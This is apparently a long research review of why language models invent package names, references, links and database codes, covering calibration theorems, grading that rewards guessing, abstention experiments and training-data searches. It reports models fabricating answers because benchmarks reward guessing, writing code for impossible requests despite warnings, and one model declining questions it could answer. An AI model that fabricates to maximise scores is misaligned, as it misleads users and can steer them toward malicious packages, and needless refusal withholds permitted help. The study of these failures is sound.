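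The proof adds up two kinds of misjudgment. Each false string that passes as valid has a probability above 1/E, so if a tenth of the false strings pass, the model generates them more than a tenth of the time. The other misjudgments are valid strings below the threshold. If these make up a tenth of real text, a tenth of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid strings there can make up at most V/E of the model's total output, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, and the rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors. The judging error is the average of these two rates, so the formula doubles it to get their sum.

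If a registry has 1,000 real names and there are a million plausible false ones, the ratio of real to false names (V/E) is 0.001. A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items would then generate false names at least 19.9% of the time.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If the model produced strings above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. A model that never errs on material it cannot learn must therefore be badly calibrated. One example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

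The result for arbitrary facts uses birthdays as its example. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. A singleton is now a question that the training text answers exactly once, not counting replies of "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the exact bound is

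error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Because of the correction terms, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model with a singleton share of 20% is 18.0% with 100 million training examples but only 7.7% with a million. Even so, this bound improves on the 2024 bound for birthdays. In the 2024 bound, the term for true and false statements would be 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound would be useless unless singletons made up more than 82% of the training examples.

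Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theorem cannot fully explain this, because DeepSeek-V3 is not a base model and the prompt invited it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist mainly because of how developers grade models.

### Can enough data remove the errors?

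Some proofs of inevitability don't rely on singletons. In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to prove that for any language model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model would get wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many inputs can still be extremely rare. For example, if the number 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth and so on, the infinitely many numbers above 20 together come up about once in a million draws.

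They prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as one likes. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, almost every question people ask will already have appeared in it. The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. A 26-letter alphabet allows 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so the proof works in principle but doesn't provide a practical way to build a model.

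Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training text comes from the same source the model has to match, so Suzuki and colleagues misread it when they set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible, because data that leave almost nothing unseen also have a singleton share close to zero, and the lower bound then disappears. Suzuki and colleagues also count a blank as an error in general, but a blank is not a fabricated identifier. Their memorizing program would never invent a package name, however little data it had.

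*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies errors in a game that continues forever. An opponent secretly picks a language, here any infinite set of strings, from a collection that the algorithm knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce an unrevealed string from the same language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors if the languages in the collection can be arranged in a numbered list.

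Panigrahi and colleagues study collections too large for any such list. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. They also construct a collection for which the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Accepting more errors does not always let an algorithm cover more of the language. For any error rate and any coverage up to one half, there is a collection for which no algorithm can improve on either.

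These results support the general idea that the lowest possible error rate depends on what is being learned as well as on the algorithm. They don't give an error rate for package names, because a registry is a finite list, while every language in the game is infinite and the algorithm is not allowed to abstain.

### Experiments that vary the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 more. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%.

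The increase agrees with the theorem in direction, but it is only half as steep as it would be for a perfectly calibrated model. The bound can still hold because miscalibration rose along with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

They then trained four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies, varying the share of facts that were singletons from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models again produced fewer false statements, and they learned faster. This is causal evidence, but it does not distinguish this view from the view that rare facts are too weakly stored. Reducing singletons also means repeating more facts, which strengthens the model's memory of them.

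A further test comes closer to separating the two, because it changed calibration while keeping the singleton share fixed. Late in training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the small T5 model overconfident about them. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%, as expected if calibration forces a model to spread probability over unseen statements. But in the GPT-2 models, which generate text in the same basic way as today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

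The 40% reduction also applies only to free generation, where the model can choose any subject and keep to facts it has high confidence in. When Miao and Kearns named a person and asked for a particular detail, the T5 model was about as accurate as before the repetition. A programmer's request for a package to do a particular task is much like this, because the model cannot instead name an unrelated package that it has learned well.

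## The view that models are trained to guess

The singleton bound applies to base models, before developers train them further as assistants. Developers could use this later training to teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a name. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to judge them give no credit for that answer. On this view, a model invents a package name for the same reason that a student answers every question on an exam where a blank scores nothing.

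### The arithmetic of grading

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting it right by naming a random date, so it scores 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

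Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on the other 40, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 false ones. If it leaves them unanswered, it gives 60 correct answers and no false ones. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the model higher when it guesses.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

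p − (1 − p) × L

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and setting L = t / (1 − t), so that the average score is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for 0.75.) At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. In the example with 100 questions, even a penalty of 1 reverses the ranking, because the guesser's score falls to 28 while the cautious model keeps its 60.

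Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. One of the nine, SWE-bench, tests models on repairing software and counts only repairs that pass a set of tests. A model gets the same zero for reporting that it can't find a suitable package as for inventing one. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the better expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

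This arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what a model should do to maximize its score. The further claim that developers have, in effect, trained models to do this is plausible, because developers compare training methods by benchmark scores, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers applies the same rule directly. Training the same model under both grading rules and counting the fabrications would be a stronger test.

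### Telling the model the penalty

A follow-up in *Nature* comes closer to an experiment. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also got slightly fewer right. When the prompt stated how the test was scored, GPT-5-mini got more right than o4-mini. It had apparently been declining some questions it could answer correctly.

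The team then tried a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores, with and without a one-point penalty, imply roughly these results:

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
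| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the prompt explained the scoring, however, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Even without the check, telling the models about a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Some guessing therefore depends on what models are told about the penalty for errors.

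Incentives do not fully explain the guessing. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They seem to overestimate their chance of being right, or to be unable to act on a low estimate. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so good behavior under explicit rules may not carry over to ordinary use.

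### Whether a model can recognize an unknown name

A model can abstain at the right time only if something inside it distinguishes what it can recall from what it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong.

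They then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Across all four types, some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second group of names is about as well formed as the first, so the model was reacting to more than their form.

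To test whether the features affect behavior, the team changed their strength while asking the chat version of the smallest model, which has two billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. The model declined much less often when the team altered its weights so that it could no longer represent this feature. In one example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but when the team strengthened the "known" feature, the model answered with made-up details. On average, though, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models tested.

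The features also affect recall. To answer a question about a player, later parts of the network have to attend to the player's name and extract the relevant fact. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made those parts attend less to the name, even when the player was famous.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features using the base model, yet the features also influence refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the signal and later training connects it to refusal. The finding supports the view that guessing depends on training, because a model may have the information it needs to abstain without having learned to use it. The smallest model still leaned toward "yes" when the team asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity.

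Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in its model Claude. Declining to answer is the default, and features for known entities suppress it. When researchers activated these features artificially, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, an invented person, played chess. The same suppression can happen without intervention if Claude recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. This could lead Claude to fabricate a reference when asked for a paper by a moderately well-known researcher.

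These results are difficult to apply to fabricated identifiers. The signal appears at the last token of a name, and in these experiments the name was in the question. When a programmer describes a task and asks for a package, the model has to produce the name itself, and it has already written the name by the time a feature could mark it as unknown. The signal should be more useful when the user supplies a name, as in the GitHub test of repository owners. Ferrando and colleagues did not test packages, links or references.

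An older approach looks for uncertainty in a model's answers instead of in its internal activity. Agrawal and colleagues used it in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite. They had a model produce references, then asked it repeatedly, in separate conversations, who wrote each one. A model tends to give the same authors each time for a real paper and different authors for an invented one. The check in the *Nature* experiment is similar but simpler.

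Asking for the same name twice would work less well for packages. Many of the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues repeated gave the same false name every time, and those names would pass a test based on agreement. In the test for references, the model is asked about a further detail, which avoids some of this problem. For packages, the model could be asked who maintains the package or when it first appeared.

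Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in another small chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. Given one answer of each kind, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a model that relied on this feature alone would still give many false answers and decline many questions it could have answered.

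### Questions that assume the thing exists

Researchers can measure guessing directly by asking models about things that do not exist, since any details in the answer must be invented. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 such terms and names. A program created them by recombining pieces of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never occur in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Absence from Dolma does not prove that something doesn't exist, and a later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample did exist, but removing those cases did not change the findings.

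For each name, Jung and Gonen asked either whether the thing existed or about one of its properties, such as its meaning, date or place of origin. They used another language model to judge whether each answer was an abstention. This is how often five of the 23 models failed to abstain on a sample of invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
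|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |

GPT-OSS almost always recognized a nonexistent term when asked whether it existed, but usually invented an answer when the question took its existence for granted. The model could evidently detect the false term but often failed to use that ability. The effect is not universal, since both Llama models were more cautious when asked about dates than about existence. Questions about meaning may also exaggerate the problem, because a reader can reasonably guess what "entermolecule chemistry" means from its parts.

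People who ask for an identifier usually assume that it exists. Someone who asks which package converts one file format to another assumes that there is such a package, and someone who asks for the reference behind a claim assumes that there is a paper. Declining to answer requires rejecting that assumption as well as admitting ignorance.

The required format can make it harder for a model to admit ignorance. In an ordinary conversation, its answer can begin with "I don't know of such a package." A prompt that allows only an install command, a list of five references or a value for a field labeled "DOI" leaves no natural place for that sentence. Once the model has written the opening of an install command, an admission of ignorance is very unlikely, because a package name almost always comes next in the training text. Smith and colleagues and Niimi both used prompts with this problem to collect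 references.

The benchmark of impossible coding requests by Dasu and colleagues is further evidence that wording matters. Overall, the models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They wrote such code for 64% of the requests that mentioned internal documentation and 43% of those that came from someone learning the language. Each request had only one of these framings, so part of the difference may come from the requests themselves. The true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 34 percentage points. Still, models seem less likely to question a request when it sounds like routine work.

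Nineteen percent of the fabricated answers included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still provided the code the user had asked for. The share was 29% for the three models with the lowest fabrication rates and 4% for the two oldest models. These figures are rough, because the automated judge agreed with human labels on this point only 67% of the time. Weak memory alone does not easily explain these answers, because they include a warning. A tendency to comply explains why the models provided the code anyway.

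A model that refused everything would also have a low fabrication rate, so Dasu and colleagues included 91 similar requests that a model could satisfy. Only one of the models' 1,547 answers to these was a wrongful refusal. The models were therefore selective in refusing impossible requests, and it seems they could refuse more of them before wrongful refusals became a problem.

### Invented things and rare ones

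Models probably have less room for caution with rare names. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real ones that occur at most 15 times in Dolma and with common ones that occur at least 500 times. They calculated how often each of eight models abstained for each type of question. Abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare names, but only 0.31 with those for common names. Models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different spelling.

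This suggests that the models' internal signal reflects whether a name is familiar rather than whether it exists. A real package that rarely appears in a model's training data may produce the same signal as an invented one. Training the model to decline more often would then prevent some fabrications but also withhold some correct names. Among the models that Jung and Gonen tested on their full collection, those that abstained most on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

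Abstentions can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found false information about something else in 17% of them. One model, when asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", correctly expressed doubt about the event but then described another incident that was also false.

### How much models differ

Models of similar ability guess at different rates, which suggests that guessing is not an unavoidable result of limited knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's main score adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are mostly questions the model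 declined to answer.

In September 2026, the lowest rates Artificial Analysis listed were 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. Versions of Claude Fable had the three highest accuracies, from 65 to 67%. The best main scores were 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so the share of all questions it gets wrong also depends on its accuracy. Two models with a rate of 50% would give wrong answers to 15% of all questions if their accuracy were 70%, but to 40% if it were 20%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest rate, is a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. OpenAI likewise wrote in its summary of the 2025 paper that a model doesn't have to be large to avoid fabrication, since any model can "abstain when uncertain".

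The companies' models differ in data, size and methods, and the developers publish few details, so comparing them does not show which part of training makes the difference. Comparing models with a common origin is more informative. Jung and Gonen tested three models that developers had trained further on specialist text. MedGemma, a medical model, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for Gemma 3, a general model of the same size. SaulLM, a legal model, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. BioMistral, another medical model, also did worse than its general counterpart, at 76% against 67%. Later training can therefore raise or lower the failure rate, although none of these comparisons isolates the effect of grading.

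### Why a name appears, and which name

A tendency to guess explains why a model answers at all, which the views based on naming rules and weak storage do not explain. It explains much less about the content of the answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, the best guess is the name most likely to be correct, but the model's estimate of that likelihood comes from what it has stored and the patterns it has learned. The incentive to answer can explain why a model invents a repository name instead of declining, but not why it produces `librepods/librepods` rather than `librepods/project`.

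Grading also cannot be the original cause of fabrication, because base models produce false statements before grading affects them. The view better explains why fabrication persists in finished assistants. If it is right, training that rewards abstention should reduce the number of false names much more than it changes their form. Their form would probably still change somewhat, because a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low would mostly stop giving guesses that vary from one attempt to the next. The remaining false names would be those it assigns a high probability, including the ones it repeats every time.

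## Are the false names coined or copied?

A name can be missing from a registry and still be common in a model's training text. Programmers refer to packages by nicknames, misspell them, and leave instructions online for packages that have since disappeared. Authors cite papers that do not exist. A model that repeats one of these names has copied it from its training text, so the comparison with "goed" would not apply.

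Some cases fall between coining and copying. When a model generates an instruction to install `@ember/service` or `huggingface-cli`, it may have copied a real string and added the claim that it is a package name.

### How to test whether a word is new

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, designed a set of tests called RAVEN to measure how much of a model's output is copied. They tested GPT-2, the largest model whose training text they could obtain. They gave it 1,000 passages of web text to continue, then searched its 7.7-billion-word training text for every word it wrote. A word counted as new only if it was absent from that text, the prompt and what GPT-2 had already written. For comparison, they ran the same search on the original human continuations.

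About two words in a thousand were new in both GPT-2's text and the human text. GPT-2's new words included "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", and 96% of them were well formed, compared with 99% of the human ones. One error was "752th", an overregularized form of "752nd".

GPT-2 seemed to use both rules and analogy. It wrote "LHAWs" as the plural of "LHAW", a string that appeared in its prompt but not in its training data, so it probably didn't rely on a similar stored word. But it also turned "torero", a bullfighter, into "tearro" and "tornro", as if the "tore" in it were a form of the verb "tear".

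GPT-2's new words were less reliable in meaning than in form. It produced 75 new acronyms with their full names, and 72% of the acronyms did not fit the names, as in "Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment (ELIGO)". In the human text, 4 of 21 new acronyms (19%) did not fit. Fabricated identifiers similarly look right but do not match anything.

Researchers who study children can treat "goed" as the child's own form because parents don't say it. McCoy and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for language models. They searched GPT-2's training text for the regularized forms of 92 irregular verbs, such as "becomed" and "teached", and found all of them. If GPT-2 had written "beginned", nobody could have known whether it had applied a rule or copied someone else's mistake. Newer training sets are much larger. Dolma, the public training set for the open OLMo models, has about three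 trillion tokens, so it probably contains far more wrong forms.

If a string appears nowhere in a model's training text, the model must have coined it. Finding the string there doesn't prove that the model copied it, because the model may have formed it independently.

### What the false package names look like

Spracklen and colleagues could not search their models' training text, but they compared 76,489 distinct false Python names with several lists of real ones. They measured similarity by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other.

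| Comparison | Share of false Python names |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 edits from the nearest real Python package | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 edits away | 37.9% |
| 6 or more edits away | 48.6% |
| Name of a package deleted from PyPI | 0.17% |
| Name of a real JavaScript package on npm | 8.7% |
| Name of a real package in one of eight other registries | 0.8% |

Few of the names look like simple typing errors, but models may still have copied some of the others, because an informal name can differ a great deal from the official one. The module name `sklearn`, for example, is five edits away from the package name `scikit-learn`. And a name that a model coins from common parts may happen to be one edit away from a real package name.

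Spracklen and colleagues expected deleted packages to be an important source of false names, because old tutorials still mention them. They used download records to find 12,871 packages that were available between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared from PyPI. Only 133 of these were among the false names.

Churilov found that at least 23 of the package names that the 2026 models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries removed. The models' training data may have mentioned these packages. But attackers choose names people are likely to type, so a model could also have generated the same names independently.

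The 8.7% of names that exist on npm could come from models confusing Python with JavaScript. Some matches are probably coincidences, because npm had 5.1 million packages at the time and many plausible names were already taken.

Deleted packages, other registries and real names within two edits would together explain less than a quarter of the false names, even if every match was copied. However, the team did not check for module names, nicknames or the names of files inside a project, and later studies found that some of these do account for false names.

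Repetition doesn't settle the question either. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated their prompts, 58% of the false names appeared more than once in ten runs. A model would repeat a false name if it had memorized it, but also if it always applied the same pattern to the same prompt.

### Names that several models produce

When two models give the same false name, both may have read it somewhere. Studies from 2024 and 2026 seem to disagree about how often models share false names. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81% of the false names were each produced by only one model. In 2026, Churilov tested five models and found 104 false names that all five produced.

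Much of the difference comes from whether one counts distinct names or mentions. In the 2024 study, each false name appeared only about twice on average, and a name that appears once can come from only one model. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names are less than 5% of the distinct false names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, or 42%. Most false names therefore come from only one or a few models, while a small group of shared names recurs often.

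Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from the name of a registered package. These could be misspellings that the models have read, or the models' own small errors, such as dropping a plural *-s*. They could also be close to a real name by chance, since the two registries hold about five million names. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 were within two edits of a registered name. He did not report the same figure for the names that only some models produced, so it's unclear whether the shared names are unusually close to real ones.

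The best evidence that models can agree through memory comes from names that Churilov had to withdraw. The stored data for earlier versions of the study listed 121 Python names as invented by all five models. Of these, 26 came only from correct import statements, in which the module's name differs from the package's, so the models had agreed on them because they were right. Churilov identified these cases with a list of about 1,157 common import names, so rarer import names may still be counted as false. Most of those would be among the names that few models produced, so even a name that only one model produced may be a correct memory.

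The remaining 104 names could come from models applying naming conventions too broadly or from shared training text. Churilov points out that tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and every model developer's training text probably includes many of the same pages. In either case, the prompt could also contribute, because all the models received the same task description and could use its words in the name.

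Comparing pairs of models does not show whether false names are coined or copied. Churilov divided the number of false names that two models shared by the number that either produced. The result was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names, or 34%. It was only 17.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both come from Anthropic. Spracklen and colleagues were also surprised to find that models from the same family gave different false names. Models from one developer presumably share much of their training text, so they should have learned both the same names and the same naming conventions from it. Low overlap between them is therefore equally hard to explain by copying or by coining.

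### False references and dead links

Agreement between models is more informative for references than for package names, because a title has many more possible forms and two models that coin titles independently will almost never produce the same one. If models mostly copied false references from shared text, different models should often produce the same ones. Naser found that when at least three of ten models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. This suggests that models coin most of their false references, or at least put them together in new ways.

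The other 4.4% are the best place to look for copied names. But some of that 4.4% may be real, because a web search confirmed 8 of 75 sampled references that Naser's automatic check had classed as false.

False references are often new combinations of familiar parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine plausible surnames from a field, titles that closely paraphrase real ones, and believable venues that never published the paper. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in false references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's publication profile, so models probably make up some authors too.

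False references also appear to spread from paper to paper. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists some publications only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues checked unmatched references against it and found a growing number that correspond to no real publication but that other papers already cite. The number has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. An author who searches for such a title may find an entry and assume that the paper exists. Models later trained on papers that cite these references could learn them as if they were real.

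This spread cannot explain where most of the false references came from. The rate of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, so the earlier models had far fewer false references to copy. The data also don't show whether an author copied a false reference from another paper or a model produced it twice. The main count may miss the most widely copied cases, because Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited its title.

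A model can also copy from its own earlier output. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers on AI. Two names wrongly added as coauthors in one reference appear again in another, for a paper of which no record exists. If a model wrote both references in one session, it may have reused the names. RAVEN would not count the second use as new.

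The archive check that Rao and colleagues used for web addresses only partly answers whether a model coined or copied them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar check but treats dead links without an archived copy as "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated". Even a complete archive could not show that a model coined an address, because the model could have copied a mistyped link from a web page.

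### Searching the training text

The direct way to tell whether a model coined or copied its false names is to search its training text for them, which requires a model whose training text is entirely public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) shows that such searches are practical. It finds exact matches between an OLMo model's output and the trillions of tokens from every stage of the model's training, usually within seconds.

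A check for copying has to search the training text for the whole name. For each position in the output, *OLMoTrace* finds the longest stretch of text starting there that occurs in the training text, then merges stretches that overlap. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged stretch may never occur as a whole. If one document contains the first two parts of a three-part package name and another contains the last two, the merged stretch covers all three parts even if no document does, and a coined name would look copied. The 2026 study's program avoids this by merging stretches only if the combined text also occurs in the training text.

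Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, ran a small test of this kind on package names. They gave models 1,085 programming questions from Stack Overflow, extracted the names in the models' import statements and checked them against PyPI. OLMo 7B produced 73 distinct names that were not on PyPI. The team found 28 of them, or 38%, in Dolma.

The researchers ran the same search for seven other models and found between 42% and 72% of the false names. But the developers of those models had not disclosed their training data, so they searched public collections of web text instead. A name missing from those collections may still have been in the real training data. The highest figure, for Llama 3 70B, is based on only 29 names.

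For each model, the team also read documents that contained five of its false names. Some names referred to files inside a programmer's own project and work only there. Others referred to classes or functions within a real package, to packages that had fallen out of use, or to code in other languages. Some packages had a different name on PyPI.

That last group includes correct code. Two of the supposedly false names from the other models, `rest_framework` and `win32com`, are real modules. Programmers install the first as `djangorestframework` and the second as part of `pywin32`. One of OLMo's names was a placeholder for the user to replace with a project name. Such names are neither coined nor misremembered, and they make the figures hard to apply to install commands.

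The 38% for OLMo is also uncertain because it comes from only 73 names, which gives a sampling range of about 28% to 50%. The true share of copied names could be lower still, because a name's presence in Dolma does not prove that the model took it from there, or higher, because the team tested a version of OLMo that had received further training on text outside Dolma. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that neither coining nor copying explains all the false names. The model apparently coined most of them, but a large minority already existed in its training data, often with a legitimate use.

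Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, used prompts from the same benchmark to study which words lead a model to a false answer. They looked for the part of a prompt that triggered the answer, put other text around it and counted how often the model gave the same answer. When they kept half the length of the prompt, OLMo 7B repeated its false packages 39.7% of the time on average and its false references 48.4% of the time.

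They then searched Dolma for documents that contained the trigger and counted how many also contained the false answer. The more often the two occurred together, the more reliably the trigger produced the answer (a correlation of 0.72 across all task types). False answers therefore seem to follow associations in the training text. This does not show that the exact false name appeared in that text, because a document counted even if the pieces of the name were scattered through it.

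One of their examples shows that such an association can lead to a wrong answer without an invented name. They gave GPT-4o a link to a machine-learning paper from October 2014 and asked for a summary. The model described a different, famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It did the same when they changed the last digits of the link and replaced the rest of the prompt with unrelated text. The model had clearly memorized this real title, but the title belonged to another link.

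A better search would count how often each false name occurs, not just check whether it occurs. A model that can't recall a real package mentioned in a handful of documents is unlikely to recall a misspelling that somebody made once. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that the long passages models copied had usually appeared many times in the training text. If copying is an important source of false names, the ones a model repeats most should also be the most frequent in its training text.

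The search also needs a control. Researchers could assemble names at random from the same parts and search the training text for those. If the random names appeared nearly as often as the model's false ones, finding a false name there would be only weak evidence that the model copied it. No published study seems to have included such a control, or to have searched a model's full training text for its false references, web addresses or database codes.

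## Regular names and arbitrary codes compared

If models learn naming patterns, teaching a model some identifiers should help it with others that follow the same pattern. Researchers can test this by comparing lexicalized identifiers, which reflect what they refer to, with arbitrary ones, which do not. The gene symbol TP53, for tumor protein p53, is lexicalized, while HP:0001337, the code for tremor in a medical vocabulary, is arbitrary. Someone who has studied a few hundred gene symbols might guess that superoxide dismutase 1 is SOD1, but knowing the code for tremor doesn't help anyone guess that ataxia is HP:0001251. Training a model on some pairs of names and identifiers should therefore improve its answers on unseen gene symbols but not on unseen codes, whereas a model that only memorizes pairs should improve on neither.

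### Training on 200 pairs

*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) ran this test on three biomedical vocabularies. The Human Phenotype Ontology gives arbitrary codes to the signs and symptoms of disease. The Gene Ontology also uses arbitrary codes, and the test used its terms for parts of the cell. The third vocabulary links protein names to gene symbols.

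The team ranked the identifiers in each vocabulary by how often they appear in PubMed Central, divided them into twenty groups and drew ten name-identifier pairs from each group. They phrased each of the 200 pairs as five questions and used these to fine-tune (train further) Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained a separate copy for each vocabulary and each direction (name to identifier and identifier to name). They tested each copy on the trained pairs and on thousands of unseen ones, and counted only exact matches as correct.

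| Task | Trained pairs gained | Unseen pairs gained | Unseen pairs lost | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Phenotype code to term | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 35.6% |
| Gene Ontology code to term | 33.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 95.3% |
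| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 59.7% |

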